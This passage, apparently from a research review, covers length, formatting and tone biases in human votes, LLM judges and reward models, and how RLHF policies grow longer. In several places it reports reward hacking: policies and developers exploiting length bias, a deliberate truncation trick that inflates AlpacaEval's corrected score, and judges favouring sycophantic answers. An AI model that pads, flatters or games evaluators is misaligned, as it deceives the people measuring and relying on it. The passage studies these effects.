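If that is right, the 54% is weak evidence of what would happen if a model became nastier on ordinary prompts, because the prompt influences both the tone of the answers and what the voter wants. The same problem could affect the positive end of the scale, because cheerful answers may be more common on light-hearted prompts or from models that are better in other ways. A table of win rates doesn't adjust for either.

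### Users comparing answers in the middle of a conversation

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) provides evidence from a different setting, the company's chat application. Users talk to a model of their choice, and the application occasionally shows that model's next answer beside another model's, with both names hidden. In September 2025, most prompts were conversational (about 12% concerned coding), the median user was 31, and nearly 89% of users had at least some college education.

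The answer on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the one on the right, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. The figures don't add up to 100% because users could also call both answers good or both bad. These are raw win rates, so they include any real advantage that wordier models had.

Scale AI's regression adjusts for differences in token count, Markdown elements (the markup behind headers, lists and bold text) and loading time. It also adjusts for whether the user had already been talking to one of the models. Scale AI doesn't publish the coefficients, but reports that preference increased with all three features. It suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but adds that some unobserved factor could explain the correlations instead.

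With all the controls on, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to eighth. The Gemini models wrote the longest answers on average, and controlling for length alone was enough to move Gemini 2.5 Pro down to fourth. GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first and Claude Opus 4 from sixth to third. Differences of this size matter because the leaderboard is close. In the adjusted ranking, GPT-5 Chat was 38 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 in third place, not much more than the 33 points that length was worth in the earlier example.

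OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth when Markdown was the only control, but stayed ninth when all the controls were applied. Scale AI used o3 through an API that didn't consistently return formatted text, so at least part of o3's disadvantage came from how Scale AI obtained the answers. This is a good reason to adjust for formatting, whether or not one also adjusts for length.

### Current practice at Arena

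Arena still uses style control. Arena's *FAQ* gives it as an example of a feature that can be added to the Bradley-Terry model. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the public release of the ranking code, includes an example notebook for the style-controlled leaderboard.

The site doesn't apply the adjustment everywhere. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, its leaderboard for models that search the web has shown the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking by default since August 2025, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. A single length coefficient averages over many kinds of prompt, and Arena judged that the average didn't apply to search.

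In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from battles that it inserts into one-to-one chats, and found two more biases: voters favoured the model on the left, and models from the same developer as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each to its regression, which began with four style features and now also corrects for these biases unrelated to length or formatting. Since June it has also run a separate leaderboard for agents (models that carry out tasks using tools), which uses signals such as file downloads and retries as well as votes.

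### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

LMSYS took the idea of style control partly from earlier work on LLM judges. AlpacaEval, a benchmark popular in 2023 and 2024, gave each model 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compared the model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. A model's score was its average win rate. Developers soon found that they could raise the score by making answers longer.

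Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would have been if both sets of answers had been the same length. They fitted this logistic model to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m\text{ beats }b)=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_m\tanh\frac{L_m-L_b}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the model under test, $b$ is the baseline, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their differences in length. The $\theta$ terms represent each model's general strength. The $\tanh$ function flattens out for large differences, so extra length matters less as the difference grows. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ measures the difficulty of instruction $x$, and the $\psi$ values let difficulty affect the two models differently.

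After fitting the model, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities over the 805 instructions. In an invented example, a model with $\phi_m=0.6$ is exactly as strong as the baseline, but its answers are all one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is $0.6\times\tanh(1)=0.46$, which gives a 61% win rate, and setting it to zero lowers the win rate to 50%.

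To see how easily a developer could manipulate the score, researchers told several models either to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, or to answer in as much detail as possible.

| Model | Original: concise | Original: standard | Original: detailed | Controlled: concise | Controlled: standard | Controlled: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
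| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

So one sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's original score by 41 points. The correction reduced that range to about 10 points and removed nearly all of the variation for Mixtral, but for Claude 2.1 it only reduced the range from 15 points to 12. The scores don't show whether the remaining variation is length bias that the regression missed or a real difference in quality. Detailed answers may be better, and very concise ones may leave things out.

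The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Dubois and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.07 for the improvement, so it could be partly luck. Chatbot Arena had no style control then, and its voters also rewarded length. The better match therefore suggests that the judge favoured length more than people did, but the corrected score may still have been biased towards length.

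The models that lost most were mainly open models that had been through preference training. A version of Mistral trained with DPO and using best-of-16 sampling fell eight places; its answers were about 28% longer than the baseline's. A version of GPT-4 with answers about 44% shorter than the baseline's rose twenty places. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with developers of open models having exploited the judge's length bias. The evidence is only circumstantial, because the ranking doesn't show what those models were like before preference training.

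The corrected score could still be manipulated. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then estimated performance at equal length from good answers only, and the corrected win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced this to 12.2%. Less drastically, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved the corrected win rate of a small Llama 3 model between 23% and 29% just by changing the length it asked for.

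AlpacaEval is now mainly of historical interest, since its judge and baseline are several generations old, but Arena and SEAL Showdown still apply versions of its regression to human votes.

### Comparing judges with tests that have right answers

Adjusting a judge's verdicts for length doesn't reveal whether the judge rewards what developers care about. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, examines this by comparing verdicts with results on tests that have known answers. It combines 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench, which has about 152,000 questions on world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The judge came from Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 open-ended questions on which a GPT-4 model compares answers with a baseline.

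The first comparison used published rankings of eight leading models. Arena-Hard-Auto's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's, but only 0.51 and 0.40 with two collections of conventional tests, LiveBench and HELM. LiveBench and HELM had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. The paper's abstract states that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures, which is stronger than these figures support. With only eight models, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.51.

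The results from training are more informative. Feuer and colleagues tested three versions of Llama 3 8B, each fine-tuned on a different instruction data set, before and after DPO on the same set of preference pairs.

| Instruction data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
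| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The judge's score rose in all three cases and more than doubled in two, while world knowledge fell by one to two points. Changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. Safety improved clearly for the Magpie model and only slightly for the others. The judge's score was therefore misleading as a measure of general progress. The answers may still have become better to read, since tests of knowledge don't measure how well a model explains something.

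Feuer and colleagues then asked judges for separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. The correlation with conciseness was weak even though the instructions told judges not to favour longer answers.

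The near-perfect correlation between style and overall verdicts is harder to interpret. The judges' instructions defined good style as varied and creative writing in a friendly tone, without long lists, generic introductions or pat summaries, so a high style score doesn't indicate heavy formatting. Each judge also gave all its verdicts in a single reply, so the style and overall verdicts may both reflect a general preference for one answer, in which case style needn't have caused the overall verdict.

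They also altered the best-scoring fine-tuned model's answers and measured how much its score fell. The score dropped by 13% when each answer was given one important factual error, by 63% when the answers were compressed, and by 96% when they were made sarcastic. GPT-4o mini compressed the answers and was told to keep every factual claim, but it may have dropped some explanations. One error in an otherwise sound answer is also a smaller change than a sarcastic tone throughout. Even so, a judge that penalises brevity much more than a false statement is a poor guide for training.

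### Whether controlling for length removes merit

Critics of these adjustments can point out that longer answers often contain more information. If voters prefer them for that reason, subtracting the effect of length penalises a model for being informative.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose voters care only about useful points, not length, and each extra useful point adds 0.5 to the log-odds of winning. Two models both make one useful point per 100 tokens, but one writes 400 tokens on average and the other 250. The first model therefore makes 1.5 more points in a typical answer and wins 68% of votes between typical answers. A regression that includes the difference in tokens can explain all of these votes with a length coefficient of 0.005 per token and equal strengths for the two models. Style control would then remove the first model's lead, even though its answers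 are more useful.

Controlling for loading time in SEAL Showdown may have removed part of a real difference in answer quality. The control moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. Thinking takes time, and Scale AI found that the thinking versions of Claude models beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, so some of the extra loading time may have led to better answers.

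The usual reply is that Dubois and colleagues use the adjusted score to estimate which model would win if the answers were equally long. In the invented example, the two models are equally informative per token, so a tie is the correct result. The adjusted score is useful to someone who plans to set the length of the answers anyway, but someone who will read the model's default output has more reason to look at the unadjusted score.

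Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a step through which the choice of model affects the verdict, while LMSYS calls it a confounder, something that distorts a comparison by influencing both sides of it. If length is a mediator, the unadjusted score is a valid measure of the model's whole effect on the vote, and the adjusted score measures the part that doesn't pass through length.

The reply holds as long as nobody treats the adjusted score as a measure of substance. LMSYS came close to doing so when it wrote that the adjusted strengths would better reflect a model's intrinsic ability. A token count can't justify that claim, because the fuller and padded egg answers both have 32 words and any adjustment for length treats them identically.

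Even the narrower question about answers of equal length is hard to settle with votes, because the estimate is right only if nothing outside the regression affects both length and preference. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer longer and more likely to be correct. The regression would count some of the benefit of correctness as an effect of length.

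Adding more features helps only with biases that somebody has thought to measure. Arena's estimates of model strength included the effects of tone and emojis until Arena began to count them, and they would still include the preference for models from the same developer if Arena hadn't looked for it. In September 2026 Arena also reported that LLM judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers, a bias that counting tokens or headers would not capture.

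LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that its analysis was observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. In such a trial the experimenter decides which answer is longer, so length no longer depends on the difficulty of the question or the ability of the model.

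## What rewriting tests show about judges and reward models

Rewriting an answer lets a researcher set its length directly, as in a randomised trial. In a typical test, the researcher writes two versions of one answer, called a counterfactual pair, that differ as nearly as possible in only one style feature. A reward model or an LLM judge then scores both. If the scores differ, the cause is either that feature or something that changed along with it. The researcher also shows the pairs to people, because if readers share the model's or judge's preference, it may be a fair judgement of quality.

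In an early test of this kind, *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), crowd workers, experts and language models compared deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Wu and Aji proposed rating each quality, such as accuracy, separately. The version published in 2025 reports that this significantly improved the language models' evaluations, especially on accuracy, but not those of the crowd workers. So human votes are an imperfect standard for these tests too. It is also hard to say how large a factual error is equivalent to a missing sentence, which is one reason later tests change a single feature and try to hold the rest fixed.

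### Why one rewrite isn't enough

Language models usually do the rewriting, and they tend to change more than the researcher asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* using film reviews. They added typos to 30% of the words, but only in reviews that began with a vowel. Then they had GPT-4o change how each review began and scored the results with a reward model, whose scores should not have depended on the first letter.

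One review began with "It", contained typos and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with "It" again, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that starting with a vowel has no effect.

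RATE, the method that Reber and colleagues built on this idea, always compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. Write $\text{Re}(y,1)$ for a version of answer $y$ that has the feature and $\text{Re}(y,0)$ for one that lacks it. If the original answer has the feature, the estimated effect on its reward is

$$r\big(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-r\big(x,\text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

and if the original lacks it, the estimate is

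$$r\big(x,\text{Re}(y,1)\big)-r\big(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

Reber and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, averaging over many answers gives the correct effect of the feature. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o has to be as likely to fix typos when adding the feature as when removing it. Those changes must also add to the reward independently, so that fixing a typo changes the reward by the same amount in a long answer as in a short one.

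In the typo experiment, as Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero while the estimate from single rewriting moved further away from zero. On several leading reward models, RATE found a much smaller effect of length than did a simple comparison of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

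Their appendix lists the scores of eight randomly chosen Reddit explanations before and after each of two rewrites for length. The scores range from about 0.08 to 0.17. When each original is compared with its first rewrite, the longer version scores higher all eight times, by 0.019 on average. When the two rewrites are compared, the longer one scores higher only five times, by 0.002 on average. Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect of length, but they show how much of an apparent length bias can come from the rewriter tidying up the prose.

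Double rewriting doesn't cancel changes that depend on whether the model is lengthening or shortening an answer. The model may add facts when told to lengthen an answer and remove them when told to shorten one. Given the brief egg answer, it could produce the fuller version or the padded one, and RATE would count the effect of either as an effect of length.

### Five features and three human votes per pair

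*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied double rewriting to five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Sycophancy here means agreeing with the user's opinions, and vagueness means making many general claims instead of a few specific ones.

They used 100 queries for each feature. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy they generated queries that express an opinion, such as that modern art is "just lazy", and for vagueness they mostly used questions about research on language processing. GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote the answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote it again to remove the feature. Four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, scored the two rewrites. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between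 them.

Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. With $R'_i$ as the version that has the feature and $R_i$ as the version without it, Bharadwaj and colleagues defined two measures over $N$ pairs:

$$\text{skew}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\text{model prefers }R'_i]$$

$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\text{model and human majority disagree on pair }i]$$

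A model can have the same skew as people and still be miscalibrated. If the model picks the flattering version in half of the pairs and people pick it only in the other half, both have a skew of 50%, but miscalibration is 100% because they disagree on every pair.

The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it only 33.7% of the time. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The reward models chose vague answers about 61% of the time, and they disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for both jargon and vagueness. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five features.

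Structure was an exception. The reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people preferred it about as often, and the two disagreed on fewer than one pair in six. The reward models also favoured sycophantic versions no more than people did. The LLM judges, however, chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. They also differed widely from people on length and vagueness.

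People disliked the longer versions, even though the regressions on votes found that longer answers win more often. But longer answers in ordinary chats often say more, whereas these were mostly meant to say the same thing at greater length. The rewriting sometimes added content anyway. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the lengthened answer about exercise recommends "at least 30 minutes daily", which the short one doesn't mention.

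The human votes were noisy. The reported agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so the 71.9% for length implies that all three people agreed on only about 16% of the pairs. Three people choosing between two answers at random would all agree 25% of the time, although the comparison isn't exact because people could also vote for a tie. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the three judges for that test were Bharadwaj and colleagues, who knew what it was for. Because the length votes were so noisy, the human verdict on any one pair is less trustworthy than the overall lean towards shorter answers, and miscalibration depends on the individual verdicts.

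Skew also doesn't measure the size of a preference. A reward model that gave every list a bonus of 0.01 points would have a skew of 100% on pairs that were otherwise equal. If three people each chose the list 54% of the time, the majority would choose it in only about 56% of pairs. Some of the gap between models and people could therefore exist because reward models apply small preferences more consistently than people do.

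### Traces in the training data, and flipped pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the origin of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. Labellers had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer in a pair was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. On the rewritten pairs, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

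A reward model could have strengthened these mild tendencies, as in the earlier example of labellers who pick the longer answer 60% of the time, but the figures don't prove it. Answers with jargon may have won in the training data because they were more expert, and 54.4% is a small majority to explain such a large disagreement with people.

Retraining is a better test of whether changing the data changes the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues found training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, so that the answer with the feature loses in every new pair. This reverses the pattern they suspected. They fine-tuned the reward models on between 500 and 1,000 of these pairs per feature, and mixed in some ordinary examples for the structure and jargon features.

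Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The results, in percentage points, varied by feature.

| Feature | Change in skew (95% interval) | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
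| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Vagueness and jargon account for nearly all of the improvement. Retraining reduced the reward models' preference for long answers, but there is no clear evidence that it made them agree more often with people about which answer was better. For structure and sycophancy, agreement with people may even have got slightly worse. The reward models had not favoured these features more than people did before retraining, and the flipped pairs reduced their preference for both, because training on pairs in which a feature always appears in the losing answer pushes a reward model to penalise the feature rather than ignore it.

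### Judges no longer agree about length

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five LLM judges on three kinds of answer pairs. In 50 padded pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded a short answer from an average of 64 words to 178, and the padding was meant to add no new facts. In 25 truncated pairs, Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete. In 50 Markdown pairs, the same content appeared once in Markdown and once as plain prose, and each judge saw every pair in both orders.

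An ideal judge would call each padded or Markdown pair a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other, so it runs from −1 to +1.

| Judge | Preference for longer, padded pairs | Correct on truncated pairs | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
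| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

All five judges could recognise a more complete answer, but they differed on padding. The paper's table and most of its discussion report these differences, but one of its main claims is that every judge preferred concise answers. That claim is probably left over from an earlier version, which confused the longer answer with the answer shown first.

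With 50 pairs, the standard error of each score could be as large as 0.14. Claude's −0.12 is therefore compatible with no preference, though its difference from Llama's +0.44 is too large to attribute to chance. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the attempted expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik kept those pairs and scored them by actual length, so the column measures a preference for length and not purely for padding.

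Newer judges may have gone from rewarding padding to penalising it. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) reran tests from an earlier benchmark, CALM, on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each of 500 questions came with two correct, complete answers, one written to be clearer. They counted how often a judge changed its verdict after they padded one answer, and subtracted how often it did so when they sent the original prompt again. They called a judge biased if the excess was clearly above 5 verdicts in 100.

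Padding the worse answer biased one of the two older judges, and padding the better answer biased neither. All five newer judges were biased, but only when the better answer was padded. Because the instructions told judges to ignore length, this is a bias against long answers under Lukassen and colleagues' definition. The newer judges may also have been judging fairly, since the better answer was better only because it was clearer, and padding could remove that advantage.

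*Reliability without Validity* (2026) also found small effects, without using rewriting. It compared differences in length with verdicts on an existing benchmark and found a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges. It warns that the result may not hold for other tasks or instructions.

### Formatting and tone

Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred Markdown, including Claude Sonnet 4, which showed no clear preference for length. The preference depended on the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose the formatted version every time on mathematics and reasoning questions (+1.00). On creative writing, their scores fell to +0.25 and 0.00, and GPT-4o preferred plain prose (−0.45). Some of the preference may be reasonable, because formatting can make a calculation easier to follow but does little for a story.

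As a human check, Soumik and a volunteer read 30 of the pairs in random order, with either version first. They could see the formatting, and Soumik knew what the test was for. Together they chose Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% for Claude and 53% for GPT-4o. Soumik excluded a third reader who picked the first answer in all 30 pairs. Soumik and the volunteer agreed only 53% of the time, and Soumik estimates that the 57% figure is uncertain by about 13 points either way.

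This doesn't fit well with the results on structure from Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose crowd workers liked structured answers about as much as the reward models did. The crowd workers judged more pairs, but there is some doubt about how GPT-4o produced the unstructured versions, because the instruction printed in the paper for removing structure is word for word the one for removing flattery. That may just be a misprint. The results might also differ because of the formatting people saw, which was a numbered list in one experiment and a mix of headers, bullets and bold text in the other. The evidence that most judges like formatting is therefore stronger than the evidence that they like it more than readers do.

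Tone can affect some judges more than length or formatting does. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. When a rewrite made the better answer cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

### When style and substance conflict

A judge that gives every answer the same score has no style bias but is useless, so *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests sensitivity to both style and substance. Its benchmark, SciStyleBench, contains 600 research ideas from machine-learning conference papers, each in 15 versions including the original. Some versions change only the style, for example by adding words, confidence or grand claims. Others add useful detail, remove the supporting argument or introduce a logical flaw, and a few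 combine a weakened idea with persuasive language.

Ji and colleagues report three measures:

- The Style Bias Index is the average absolute difference between the score of a restyled idea and that of a neutral paraphrase. (The published formula also includes the score of a plain version, but this cancels out.)
- The Substance Recognition Rate is how often a judge gives the stronger of two versions a higher score.
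- The Adversarial Win Rate is how often a plainly written strong idea outscores a weak one with persuasive packaging.

Across four general-purpose judges and three amounts of background literature, the averages were 0.566, 50.4% and 55.4%. Because equal scores count as failures, the 50.4% does not necessarily mean the judges were guessing. A judge can fail by scoring the two versions equally or by preferring the wrong one. Results also varied widely between judges. Without any background literature, Qwen3.5-4B put the strong idea ahead of the embellished weak one 94% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 1% of the time.

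A judge can have low style bias and still fail to distinguish ideas by quality, so the two measures belong together. When OpenReviewer received a fixed set of papers as background, its style bias was only 0.078, but it never scored a stronger idea above a weaker one. Ji and colleagues attribute this to its scores being nearly identical.

The Style Bias Index uses absolute differences, so it doesn't show whether grand claims raise or lower a score, and random variation in scoring would increase it. Style affected clarity scores most, but that difference may be deserved because a wordier description can be less clear. Human annotators checked 320 rewritten pairs and judged that 93.1% preserved the scientific substance. The figure was 87.5% for the version with the most hype, so some of its change in score could reflect changed content.

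### Telling a judge to ignore style

Changing a judge's prompt is the easiest remedy, but it has had mixed results. Soumik asked judges for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. This reduced the preference for Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. But the preference for longer answers rose from −0.04 to +0.26 for GPT-4o and from −0.12 to +0.06 for Claude.

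A more elaborate prompt combined the analysis with a scoring rubric. Each comparison was run twice with the answers swapped, and counted as a tie if the verdicts differed. This raised agreement with human votes on the MT-Bench benchmark from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges, and Claude's preference for Markdown rose slightly, to 0.73. A judge can therefore agree with people more often while its measured style preference gets stronger. Soumik found no strategy that reduced the preference for length in every judge.

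Ji and colleagues asked judges to consider the influence of style before scoring. For the four general-purpose judges, average style bias rose from 0.566 to 0.581, and recognition of substance improved only from 50.4% to 55.1%. Training a small model to identify each text's style and pass that information to the judge worked better. Style bias fell to 0.501, and the rate at which strong ideas beat embellished weak ones rose from 55.4% to 89.9%. The tests covered the kinds of rewriting that Ji and colleagues had defined, so they don't show whether the small model would recognise a style of persuasion that nobody had labelled.

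### From scores to trained policies

Even a perfect rewriting test would measure only what a score rewards. In the earlier Gaussian example, a test that changed length without affecting quality would find the reward for length, but that reward explains only 25 of the 40 tokens that training added. The other 15 came from the link between length and quality, which the test would not measure. A similar test would find that list items had no effect on the reward, although training added those too.

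A large reward for emojis may have no effect on training if the reference policy never uses them, because the policy never produces one for the reward model to score. Skew predicts behaviour even less well, since it gives only the direction of each preference, while the shift in the policy depends on the preference's size.

Reber and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature carries over to a model trained on it. Their rewrites, like those in the other tests, come from a model told to change one feature. A policy under training can change many features at once, and it may find combinations that score well but that nobody has tested.

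## Training experiments with rewards meant to measure quality

The most direct way to find out what a reward does to a policy is to train one and measure its answers. Singhal and colleagues did this for length in 2023, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models that had already learnt to follow instructions. They used three sets of preferences, all meant to capture how helpful an answer is:

- WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of long answers to general questions, and people chose the better answer.
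- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical site StackExchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as better.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chat replies. A language model wrote both replies, with an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" for the one that would count as worse.

They fitted a reward model to each set and then ran PPO with a KL penalty. Answers grew longer in all three cases.

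| Data | Tokens before PPO | Tokens after PPO | Gain in reward | Gain within length bins | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

These figures probably understate the growth, because test answers were capped at about 256 tokens. The Stack policy's average is at that limit, so nearly all of its answers must have reached it. DPO also lengthened answers on the same data, to 164, 248 and 68 tokens, so the growth was not specific to PPO.

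### How much of the gain came from longer answers

The last two columns come from the comparison within 20-token bins mentioned earlier. Singhal and colleagues averaged the change in mean reward over the bins $b$ and called the result the non-length reward gain:

$$\text{NRG}=\sum_b w_b\left(\bar r_b^{\text{ after}}-\bar r_b^{\text{ before}}\right)$$

The weight $w_b$ is the bin's share of all answers from before and after training combined. If the policy only shifts from short answers to long ones, and answers of a given length score the same as before, the statistic is zero.

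The boiled-egg answers fall into two length bins, 7 words and 32 words. Suppose the reward counts only useful pieces of information, not length. As before, the reference policy gives the brief answer 96% of the time, the fuller one 3% and the padded one 1%. The exact solution with $\beta=1$ gives these figures.

| Bin | Share before | Mean reward before | Share after | Mean reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
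| 7 words | 96% | 1.00 | 61% | 1.00 |
| 32 words | 4% | 3.25 | 39% | 3.95 |
| All answers | 100% | 1.09 | 100% | 2.15 |

The reward rises by 1.06 overall. It does not change within the short bin, but rises by 0.70 within the long bin because the fuller answer becomes more common relative to the padded one. The long bin holds 21.5% of the combined answers, so the non-length gain is $0.215\times0.70=0.15$, or 14% of the total, even though the reward measures only substance. The non-length share would be zero with the word-counting reward, so a low share is compatible with either reward.

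The 2% for WebGPT is also less reliable because PPO lengthened those answers so much that few bins contained answers from both before and after training. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with a KL penalty three times as large, which kept the two sets closer together. The shares were then 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD. Stack's share may be high because its answers started near the token limit and had little room to grow.

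### Rewarding length alone

Singhal and colleagues next replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens, and they set $L$ to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For comparison, they also took eight samples from the starting model and kept the longest. The table gives each policy's average length and its win rate against the starting model, judged by the panel of simulated annotators.

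| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| PPO, length reward | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| PPO, length reward, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight samples | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

The panel rated the length-only policies about as highly as those trained on learned rewards, given that the standard error of a win rate is about two points with 500 prompts.

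On Stack, all four methods produced answers of about 250 tokens and won 57–59% of the time. A length bias in the panel could fully explain these results. Longer technical answers might also be more useful, which would produce the same pattern.

That explanation doesn't work for the other two data sets. On WebGPT, the length-only policy's answers were only 18 tokens longer than the starting model's, but they won 56% of comparisons. Picking the longest of eight samples gave even longer answers, which won just 48%. On RLCD, too, the policies with the longest answers had no clear advantage. Training on length must have changed something besides length that the panel liked. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the policy had to reach the target by writing more descriptive answers. Another possibility is that training mainly removed very short answers,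 some of which may have been failures, whereas picking the longest of eight samples would tend to favour rambling ones. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

Beating the starting model is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward has taught a policy anything about quality, because a formula that ignores what the answer says does equally well. The two kinds of training can still produce different policies. On WebGPT, one policy writes about twice as much as the other, and the panel never compared them directly. If the panel favours length, it also overrates the 230-token answers.

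### Changing PPO, then changing the preferences

To find the cause, Singhal and colleagues first changed the PPO stage in four ways while keeping the reward models the same. They tripled the KL coefficient, rescaled the rewards using a running mean and standard deviation, subtracted a penalty for length, or dropped long answers from the updates.

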